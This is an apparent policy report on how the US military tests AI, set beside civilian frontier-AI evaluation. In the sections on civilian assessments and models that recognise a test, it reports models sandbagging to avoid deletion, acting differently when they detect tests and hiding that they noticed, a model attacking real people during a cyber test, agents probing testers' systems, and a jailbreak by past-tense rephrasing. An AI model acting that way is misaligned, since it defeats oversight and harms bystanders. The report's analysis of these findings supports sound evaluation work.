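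Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger a retest, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system. Testers must help detect changes in the incoming data promptly and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. For the detector, the trigger might be a fall from 85 to 80 per cent in monthly spot checks of 400 vehicles, which would be unlikely to happen by chance alone. Someone would have to watch footage that the detector left unmarked, because its output doesn't show the vehicles it missed.

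The Director can approve exceptions to any of these procedures for systems on the department's test oversight list. The manual doesn't name anyone who can approve exceptions for other systems. Under the manual, the heads of the services and agencies are responsible for following the procedures, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment enforces them for systems where that official makes the main purchasing decisions.

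### The guidebooks for developmental testers

Developmental testers follow separate guidance from the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components" because their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complex ways on the training data, and because developers change the systems quickly.

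The guidebook's more important point is that these features undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests, since comprehensive testing is out of reach for most ordinary software too. CSIAC (2025), a defense information centre for software and cyber security, explained in slides about the guidebook that evaluation would have to draw on more than the tests a team has run. The testing office's own web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, uses milder language, describing comprehensive testing as "challenging" and the methods for assessing AI as "still emerging".

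The guidebook's main addition to the manual is advice about the period before operational testing. It recommends involving testers while developers are still collecting data and planning how soldiers will use the system. A tester who joins the drone project at that stage can ask for dusk footage before training starts. The tester can also replace a requirement to find vehicles "reliably" with one that specifies a detection rate, a time of day and a kind of terrain. The guidebook also recommends formal methods to supplement physical tests.

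The guidebook also separates machine learning from what it calls procedural AI, in which programmers write the rules. It treats procedural AI as "just software" for testing purposes, so standard methods apply. The boundary is therefore learned behaviour, as it was in the commission's argument. The guidebook discusses reinforcement learning briefly and leaves a fuller treatment, along with the emerging problems of testing generative AI, to future releases.

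In September 2025 the same office added the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, whether their behaviour is learned or follows complicated written rules. Removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook acknowledges that the performance of black-box components is unknown in untested scenarios, and that the department's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature.

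The guidebook offers some practical help with a type of AI that the manual excludes. It suggests written assurance arguments, attacks on the system, and safeguards that take over when the system leaves its permitted limits. Testers might also certify a system one task at a time, as they would a trainee, and record its internal decisions during a trial. For the drone that learned to search a valley, this record could show whether it turned away from a truck because it failed to detect the truck or because it detected the truck but prioritized saving fuel.

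It is less useful to the brigade with the supply-planning aid, because its scope excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". So neither the manual nor the September guidebook covers the aid, and the February guidebook leaves the problems specific to it for later.

Both guidebooks are advisory. The one on autonomous systems states that "this guidebook is not a directive", and the other describes itself as consensus-based guidance. Other rules, such as the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, can still bind the systems the guidebooks discuss.

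### The AI office's guidance on generative AI

The AI office (CDAO) has worked on generative AI, which the testers' rules leave out. In August 2023 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima within the office to study it. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the same month as the manual, lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical problems that affect where the military can use generative models, along with made-up answers, poor explanations and security flaws. The task force advised leaders to use generative AI only where it is well suited, and wanted test teams to join pilot projects.

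It also said that purchasing rules designed for hardware significantly hindered continuous testing. If that is right, adding requirements from the older system could make testing worse. The task force recommended its own closure and passed its work to permanent offices. The AI office would look for new test techniques and adopt them, with support from the Director's office.

Two days after the manual took effect, the AI office announced a toolkit for people running generative AI projects. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a "technical resource" that takes much of its content from an earlier toolkit for AI in general. It adds 33 tools for generative AI and a guide to help users decide whether such a model suits their task. The guide could help the brigade before any testing begins, since an ordinary scheduling program might plan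 fuel deliveries better than a generative model.

The CDAO describes its broader AI Assurance Toolkit as a "self-evaluation resource". Self-evaluation can help a team notice neglected risks, but the people assessing a project often want it to succeed. It doesn't replace independent testers who use test problems the developers have never seen. The CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* web page also offers four frameworks, which cover testing of models, integrated systems, human users and operations. None is specifically about generative AI.

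DefenseScoop (2024) reported in February that the AI office had also hired the company Scale AI to build a framework for testing language models with benchmarks and user feedback. The company said the work would help the department's test policies mature enough to address generative AI, but the manual still excluded generative AI ten months later.

In another project, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested chatbots for military medicine. They compared three language models and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Fox in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. This shows that testers can find faults in generative AI without waiting for a complete theory, but the count doesn't measure how often a doctor would encounter one.

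Progress since then seems to be at an early stage. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, described how universities and companies test language models less rigorously than defense testing requires, and proposed an "initial set" of conditions for testers to vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the department to make benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) a formal part of its testing. Benchmarks would make competing models easier to compare, but the manual's rule about withholding some data from developers would need to apply to them, because a model trained on published questions can score well without being able to plan.

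Advice alone may not change much, since officials have acknowledged that military AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported this from GAO's October 2026 audit.

### Whether the manual has changed

The department's public records show no revision or cancellation of the manual. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of current manuals, includes it under its original date, with no change number or related memo. The list's latest entry is from July 10, 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a change to the acquisition framework in April 2026 but none to the general testing instruction between December 2024 and that date.

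Neither list would show an exception the Director had granted to a single programme, so the lists are evidence that the rules are still in force, but not that every programme follows them.

### Honest scoping or a gap

The Director's office was arguably right to leave generative AI out. Its procedures rely on labelled answers, known training data and a defined use, and a general-purpose language model often has none of these. If the office had extended the rules to such models, testers might have calculated accuracy scores that meant little and given commanders unjustified confidence. Task Force Lima and the National Academies committee had also found the test methods for these models lacking. Because the exclusion is explicit, testers at least know that they can't rely on the manual.

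Many of the manual's rules don't depend on how a model learned. Testers can check whether staff officers notice a bad plan, whether a system's performance changes after an update, and whether anyone can restore the previous version. They can also write new planning problems and keep them from the vendor. Reinforcement learning and generative AI make some of these tests harder, but the tests are still useful. The office could have kept these duties for all AI and excluded only the procedures that need labelled data.

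The exclusion also removes a duty that would be especially useful for commercial models. For a covered system, the programme manager must ensure that operational testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. Vendors of language models often refuse to share such information, and the department has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than afterwards. If a vendor still refused, the department would at least have to decide whether to buy without that evidence, or grant an exception that names the missing information.

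The gap matters more now that use has spread. The Department of War (2026) plans to give three million personnel access to leading commercial models, and 1.3 million people were already using its GenAI.mil service by May 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Those numbers don't show how much risk the military has taken on, because many uses may be as minor as shortening a memo. Running a full operational test for each minor use would waste scarce testers' time.

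A mistake by the supply-planning aid could leave a unit without fuel, but the exclusion applies to it just as it does to the memo, because it depends on the type of AI and not on the consequences of an error. That seems to be the exclusion's main flaw. The office had good reasons not to prescribe a complete test for language models in 2024, but the lack of one didn't justify dropping the AI-specific duties for uses where an error could kill people.

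## How the military findings compare with civilian assessments

Civilian testers mostly study general-purpose models, which the Director's manual leaves out. Since 2023, governments and scientists outside defense have published their own assessments of how reliable tests of these models are, often in wording close to the commission's. The findings do partly agree, but defense testers usually want to know whether a system will do its job, while many civilian testers want to know whether a model could cause severe harm.

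### Two traditions of testing

In *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, a comment to NIST, Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024) sorted the people who test AI into four schools. The established school, TEVV, aims to certify systems through careful measurement, and they associate it with NIST and similar government laboratories. Another builds benchmarks to rank models. A third borrows from psychology and tries to measure underlying abilities instead of scores on particular tasks. The newest is closest to the AI companies. Its members use tests they call "evals" to look for dangerous abilities in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues traced its methods to cybersecurity and considered it the furthest from TEVV.

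If a language model drafts supply plans for a brigade, a specialist in test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) would test whether the plans get fuel to the right place. An AI evals researcher would test whether the model could help an intruder break into the supply network, or whether it would hide a mistake from the officer using it. Good results on one kind of test are weak evidence of good results on the other.

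A high score can also be good news in military testing and bad news in civilian testing. A detector that finds 95 per cent of trucks is good, but a model that correctly answers 95 per cent of questions about making a pathogen is dangerous. Testers therefore worry about opposite errors. Test questions that leaked into the training data will make a score too high, which could mislead an Army that is buying a detector. Someone checking for dangerous knowledge could instead be misled by a score that is too low because the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

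Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought frontier models need "fundamentally different approaches" to testing, which is close to the commission's call for an entirely new type. But their reason was that these models can take on many tasks with little extra training, whereas the commission stressed brittle systems whose limits are hard to find. Evidence that a model has too many uses to test doesn't show that a drone detector, which has only one, needs a new kind of test.

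### The common ground

The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of research that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, runs its own tests and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

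Like defense testers, civilian testers accept that a clean result doesn't prove a system is free of faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that the risk may still be high when testers find nothing, because teams with little access or few resources often miss faults. They also note that results depend heavily on the examples and wording a tester chooses, which makes it hard to show that a model can't do something. In one study they cite, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

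AISI's staff are similarly cautious about their own results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They reported "no confirmed instances", which is weaker than claiming the models won't do it.

The civilian bodies also agree with the defense advisers that laboratory results predict behaviour in the field poorly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models then made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In the drone experiment, by contrast, the detectors stayed the same while the light changed.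 In a medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

NIST's framework makes the same point more mildly, noting that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that appear in use. The 2025 edition of the international survey had already described evaluations as spot checks that often miss hazards. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

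Both military and civilian evaluators also have difficulty inspecting how these systems work. Bengio and colleagues found that the techniques for explaining a model's outputs need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them. They contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Nobody can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar argument about flight-control computers, saying that engineers cover what tests can't by understanding the design.

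Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. The Defense Department's manual requires testers to include users in operational tests for much the same reason.

### Five points of comparison

The military and civilian communities largely agree on what tests can't do. They differ more in what they test, what they fear, what evidence they use, who judges that evidence and what happens when it falls short.

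| | Defense findings | Civilian assessments |
|---|---|---|
| What people test | A system with a stated mission, such as finding vehicles in drone footage | Mostly general-purpose models, before anyone knows all their uses |
| Failure they fear | The system doesn't do its job, or an enemy defeats it | The model helps someone cause harm, or acts against its developers' and users' intentions |
| Evidence that counts | Realistic trials with typical users; simulation alone is not enough for a major programme | Benchmarks, attacks by expert teams, simulated scenarios and some records of real use |
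| Who judges | For major programmes, a Director with a legal right to see the records | The developer, and any outsiders the developer lets in |
| When evidence falls short | Congress gets the Director's report, but production can go ahead | The developer mostly decides under its own policy, although a few governments have begun to set rules |

The first row matters most, because a stated mission makes many testing problems easier. The Army can say that its detector will fly mostly over farmland in daylight, estimate how often it will meet fog, and weight the test results to match. A company that releases a chatbot can't say what share of conversations will be about chemotherapy doses, for example, and it can't test every possible use.

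NIST's framework is closer to the military approach in that it tells organisations to define a system's purpose and setting before measuring its risks. It was also written for any organisation that uses AI, including one that gives a general-purpose model a single job, as a brigade does when it uses a language model only for supply plans. The department could therefore test such a model for a stated mission, even if the company that made it could not.

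Military and civilian concerns overlap more than the table suggests. Commanders also worry about weapons that do things nobody ordered, and civilian scientists worry about unreliable medical advice. But civilian testers give much more attention to a model's aims. AISI describes tests for misaligned behaviour as "still nascent". These tests must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. This question does not arise for the drone detector, which can only draw boxes around the objects it detects.

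Civilian developers can learn from an enormous number of real conversations every day, while an army may go years without using a system against a capable enemy. But the companies hold the records. Bengio and colleagues list missing information about training data, safety problems and internal test results among the main obstacles to judging AI systems from outside the companies.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would provide "exclusive data" for grading how models perform in selected areas. If developers can't see the data beforehand, the platform will serve the same purpose for commercial models as the independent test dataset is meant to serve for military ones. The platform wouldn't show that the selected areas resemble a buyer's own use, so the brigade would still have to write its own supply problems.

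The difference in who judges is greatest for major weapon programmes, where the Director has a right of access, whereas AISI depends on cooperation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. A contractor that excluded the Director from testing would have no approved test plan and could not take a major weapon into full production.

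Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take the company's word for, and put the best current practice at the lowest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

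The military's advantage is smaller in practice than in law because most of its AI has been developed outside the rules for major programmes. A language model bought as software might not get the full attention of the Director's office or have a civilian tester with a right of access.

When the evidence is poor, both the military and civilian systems leave the decision with people who have reasons to proceed. The Director can't stop production. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated policies on managing the risks of more capable models, and most of them remain voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

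In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This practice of treating missing evidence of safety as a reason to act has no close military counterpart. If the Army followed the same rule, it would restrict its detector to daylight until someone had tested it at dusk.

### Models that recognise a test

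A model is evaluation-aware if it can recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model's test results could be reliable even if it recognised every test, provided this did not change its behaviour.

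Ordinary software can detect a test too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Engineers had deliberately programmed it to do this, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A language model can detect a test without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing and test scenarios often look artificial.

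AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Testers run 299 trials and see no misbehaviour, which would normally support a claim that it misbehaves at most once in 100 times. But if it suspected a test in 96 per cent of the trials, only the other 4 per cent could have revealed anything. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test is then:

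0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25

Even after the clean run, the model could misbehave in up to a quarter of cases where it doesn't suspect a test. The risk in real use depends on how often it suspects a test there too. If it does so only 10 per cent of the time, it could misbehave in up to 22.5 per cent of all real tasks. If it is as suspicious in real use as in testing, the limit returns to 1 per cent. Testers therefore can't judge how misleading a test is from the 96 per cent figure alone. They also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real work, and whether the suspicion changes its behaviour.

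There is little evidence on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line to the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and used one task, chosen because it had looked the most revealing, and peralice calls it "very tentative". It is still direct evidence that the belief that it is being tested can affect a model's behaviour much more than its predecessor's.

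Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read some of the model's internal states. According to cheema, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Asking the model, or reading what it writes, may not reveal whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS reports that in AISI's testing, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness.

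A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by compromising software they worked on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in other companies' models. If believing that a situation is fake makes a model more reckless, a test could overstate the danger rather than understate it.

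Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think the setting is simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a simulation and could do so again. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. A higher pass rate can't settle the disagreement, because either could produce it.

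Defense guidance offers little help with this problem. NSCAI's summary of its chapter on confidence does not mention systems that recognise a test, which is unsurprising for 2021. The Director's manual does not cover the models in which the problem appears, and the developmental testers' guidebook leaves them to later editions. The closest defense concern is the backdoor, which also makes a system behave well in a test and badly later. Guarding the training data helps prevent backdoors because attackers plant them, but it would do little against a model that has learned from ordinary text what a test looks like.

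Military tests could be unusually easy to recognise. Units on exercise commonly begin their messages by repeating the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. A language model reading those messages would see an explicit statement that the situation wasn't real, much as Fable 5.2 did in the line peralice added. The label protects people, so the Army can't simply drop it. Testers could remove it from the model's copy, as long as nothing the model does can reach a real unit.

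### Whether the agreement adds weight

Agreement between military and civilian assessments could be a reason to give the verdict on testing more weight. Defense advisers studied mostly detectors, vehicles and weapons, while civilian scientists studied mostly language models and had different employers and concerns. If both groups concluded that tests can't justify the confidence people place in them, that conclusion is arguably more likely to be true than if only one group had reached it.

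How much more likely depends on whether the groups reached it independently. Suppose a body would endorse the verdict 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, since people who study testing tend to think it needs more study. Starting from even odds, one such finding raises the probability that the verdict is true to 69 per cent:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

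A second, independent finding raises it to 84 per cent:

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.4²) = 0.84

If the second body merely adopted the first one's view, the probability stays at 69 per cent.

The civilian assessments are not independent of one another and are closer to one body of opinion than to four. Nine AISI staff served in the secretariat of the 2026 international survey. Ten of the survey's contributors, including Bengio, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and four more of that paper's co-authors informally reviewed the survey. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, describes an emerging consensus that the gap exists, but it relies on the same survey, to which the OECD had contributed.

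NIST's agreement with the commission can't count as independent confirmation either. The commission had asked NIST to provide the metrics and tools that defense testers lacked, and Congress ordered NIST's risk management framework in the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The framework uses the term TEVV throughout.

The two communities are also linked. RAND, whose researchers judged the department's test methods inadequate in 2019, reviewed the 2026 survey. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, became RAND's president in 2022. The commission included employees of Microsoft and Google, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind were among the survey's industry reviewers. One of Gruetzemacher's co-authors worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers. Brundage and colleagues promise "justified confidence", a term the commission also used, though both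 could have taken it from earlier work on assurance.

AISI is only loosely civilian. It tests models in "domains critical to national security", according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency, helped it secure its tests in 2026.

These links are real but fairly weak. Reviewing a draft is a much smaller role than writing it, and none of the 15 commissioners appears in the survey's lists of writers, advisers or individual reviewers. More importantly, the evidence is largely separate. The commission reported before the release of ChatGPT, and the National Academies committee relied on interviews with Air Force testers and the history of Project Maven. Bengio and colleagues relied on experiments with language models, many of them from 2024 and 2025. A reader could repeat the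 experiment with the warmer chatbots without trusting the commission's report.

The military and civilian evidence both support roughly the same claim, that good results in one set of conditions are a poor guide to behaviour in others when nobody understands how the system produces its results. Their agreement adds some weight to that claim, but little to the commission's stronger claim that the military needs an entirely new type of testing. The civilian evidence for new methods comes mostly from models with no fixed use, some of which can recognise tests, and neither problem applies to a drone detector. That evidence applies much better to the language models the department has bought since.

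### What each could take from the other

Defense testers could start by measuring whether a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test. They could give the supply-planning model the same problems with and without the exercise label and compare how often it hides a shortage from the officer. A gap as large as 34 against 7 per cent would show up within 100 runs of each kind. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 5 and 2 per cent, they would need nearly 600 of each. A computer can do that many quickly, but someone has to check the plans.

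Defense testers could also learn to examine how a model passed. Unlike a detector, an agent with access to a computer may try to break into the testers' systems to look up the answers. AISI built software to spot cheating in its evaluations and treats the number of attempts it finds as a minimum, because the software may miss some. In one cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. Testers who recorded only whether an agent completed its task would miss such behaviour in a successful run.

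Civilian testers could borrow from military ranges, where testers have long had to run realistic tests without hurting bystanders. After the attack on real people, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By October it had tightened that access, begun monitoring tests live, reviewed its test design, and resumed most of the work. Tighter access makes the tests safer but probably less realistic. Missile testers face the same trade-off and deal with it partly by clearing a large area and fitting the missile with a means of destroying it in flight.

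The legal arrangements would be even more valuable, because civilian evaluators have no general equivalent of the rules that stop a contractor from setting the criteria for its own weapon and that give Congress the Director's full report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They would let companies and auditors publish shortened findings to protect secrets, but boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version.

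They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with especially strong requirements for defense. This may be the most practical way to combine civilian auditing with military testing, because the department can refuse to buy from a company that denies auditors access. Auditors could examine the general-purpose model and the company behind it, and military testers could then test the finished system with soldiers on its actual task. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments might exempt systems from testing on national security grounds, and they urged military and intelligence agencies to participate actively in civilian work on testing.

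## How the findings entered acquisition rules, 2020 to 2024

The commission could only advise, so its findings affected programme managers, the officials who run purchases, only after Congress, the White House or the Defense Department put them into a rule. All three issued AI rules between 2020 and 2024, and many resemble what the commission recommended. But defense advisers had been asking for similar things since 2010, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. The commission is much more likely to have influenced a later rule if the rule cites it or copies its wording, or if records show that the drafters were responding to it.

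Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* described the commission's plan to work with Congress, the White House and the department's AI centre, mainly to get proposals into the next defense authorisation act, the annual law on defense policy. The plan makes it plausible that the commission influenced the act, but it doesn't show which provisions resulted from the commission's work.

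### Principles, a memorandum and a pathway

The earliest of these rules were five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, a year before the commission's final report. He took them from the Defense Innovation Board, another group of outside advisers. The principle on reliability, which matters most for testing, requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses for as long as the system exists. Someone buying the drone detector therefore had to state what it was for and keep testing it after delivery. But the Secretary set no procedure or passing score and provided no money, so a sentence in a test plan might have been enough to comply.

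Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum on Responsible AI in May 2021, less than three months after the commission's final report. It gave programme managers no new test to run. According to GAO, it set six priorities, one of which was to earn the trust of military users, partly through a testing "framework that integrates real-time monitoring". In the passage that the National Academies committee quoted, the commission had asked for a "framework and culture that integrates testing as a continuous part" of a system's life, and for monitoring while the system runs. The similar wording and close dates suggest borrowing but don't prove it, because the phrase could have started in the department's own drafts.

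In June 2022 Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". Those on testing included building the framework Hicks had promised in 2021. Another line of effort was to write standard contract language covering independent government tests, vendor documentation, monitoring, and data rights. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that Hicks also rejected the idea that an ethical review before purchase or a last check before fielding would be enough. This position is close to the commission's argument for continuous testing.

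The department assigned the lines of effort to offices, so again little changed immediately for programme managers. The services and agencies had to find the people and money themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was naming officials to lead Responsible AI. NSCAI had wanted a full-time senior official in each service, because people in national security agencies typically did this work part-time as volunteers. The pathway let a service either hire someone or designate an existing employee.

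### The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

The strongest testing rules of this period apply only to weapons. In January 2023 the Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive doesn't apply to the drone detector if the drone is unarmed. If the drone is armed and the detector only suggests trucks for an operator to choose from, the system is semi-autonomous, and the directive's testing rules apply. If the drone selects and attacks trucks itself, three senior officials must also approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, mostly supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

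Much of this was already in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). That version required rigorous verification and validation, realistic developmental and operational testing, and new tests after changes. The department gave advances in technology, its own reorganisation and the security environment as its reasons for the 2023 update, and described the core as unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The differences that matter for testing are narrower:

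| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| AI components | No separate rule | Tests must verify that the AI is robust according to its design requirements |
| Adapting to new data | No rule | Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogramme the algorithms |
| A new operating state after the first operational test | Always tested | Tested as the Director directs |
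| Monitoring after fielding | No general rule | The service must arrange it, to spot changes that call for more testing |
| Modified weapons | No guidance on when to repeat the senior review | A new review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures differ substantially |

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". The new wording more accurately reflects what trials can show. Like the commission's "justified confidence", it has the weakness that nobody attached a number to it, though the department did tell the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

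The 2023 version is stricter in some respects, but its rule on operating states is looser. An operating state is a condition such as searching, tracking or returning to base. If an update let the armed drone keep searching after losing its radio link, the 2012 version would have required the department to test that new state. Under the 2023 version, the extent of the testing depends on what the Director asks for, although the programme must still check that critical safety features haven't got worse. This discretion makes sense for trivial changes, but it relies on the Director's office, which lost about half its staff in 2025.

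The directive comes closest to the commission's recommendations in its rules on monitoring and modified weapons. Scharre thought the monitoring rule addressed the brittleness of AI, which was also the commission's main worry. The directive doesn't mention the commission, but it does require weapons with AI to be consistent with the 2022 pathway. The commission's ideas could have reached the directive by that route, through the 2021 memorandum. Other apparent matches are coincidences. For example, the 2023 directive makes new testing methods a research priority, but so did the 2012 version.

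Programme managers now had to run the reprogramming test, plan the monitoring, and determine whether a change required another senior review. The department also required programmes to document why a weapon didn't need that review. Scharre described this as adding a box to check so that no weapon would be overlooked. None of these duties came with funding. Even the working group that supports the reviews has no travel budget, and its members' home offices pay their expenses. The under secretary had to develop training and certification for testers, which could eventually supply better-qualified staff.

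The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. It is unclear how often weapons have gone through the review. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). Asked in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. A secret review could have taken place, but there is no public evidence that the process has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

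### The chief tester's strategy

DOT&E wrote its own strategy in June 2022 and published an implementation plan in April 2023, with five pillars and 12 lines of effort. AI comes under the fourth pillar, on weapons that change over time. DOT&E's stated goal for AI-enabled systems is to adequately assess their "operational and ethical performance."

The effort began with a science and technology plan that DOT&E released in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2024, acting Director Raymond O'Toole recounted this history and credited the office's own leaders. The commission's draft was already circulating when the plan came out, so it may have influenced the effort, but the evidence for that is thin.

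The strategy did not directly affect programme managers until December 2024, when the office made it binding policy through the new instruction on operational testing and five manuals, including the one on AI. O'Toole called the AI manual "an initial starting point" for developing best practices.

The office sponsored the research in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024). The harness is a shared software platform where testers can try out research methods and work through example cases. In fiscal 2024 the office also set up a repository of software testing tools and held a workshop on trust in AI. Its six-week summer internship trained 45 students in software and cyber security testing. These efforts are useful but small, and O'Toole wrote that the test workforce could not realistically keep growing even though the need for testing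 was, if anything, increasing.

### Congress and the White House

The AI provisions in the annual defense authorization acts of these years mostly called for studies, reports and guidance. The fiscal 2021 act required the Secretary to assess whether the department had the resources and expertise to buy responsibly developed AI. The fiscal 2022 act required performance metrics for the department's adoption of AI, but the commission had complained about a lack of metrics for whether AI could be trusted.

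The clearest case of adoption is in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. It required the White House budget office to take into account, among other things, the commission's recommended practices, the Key Considerations, when writing guidance on AI for federal agencies. But that guidance did not cover AI in national security systems, so the requirement had little effect on weapons.

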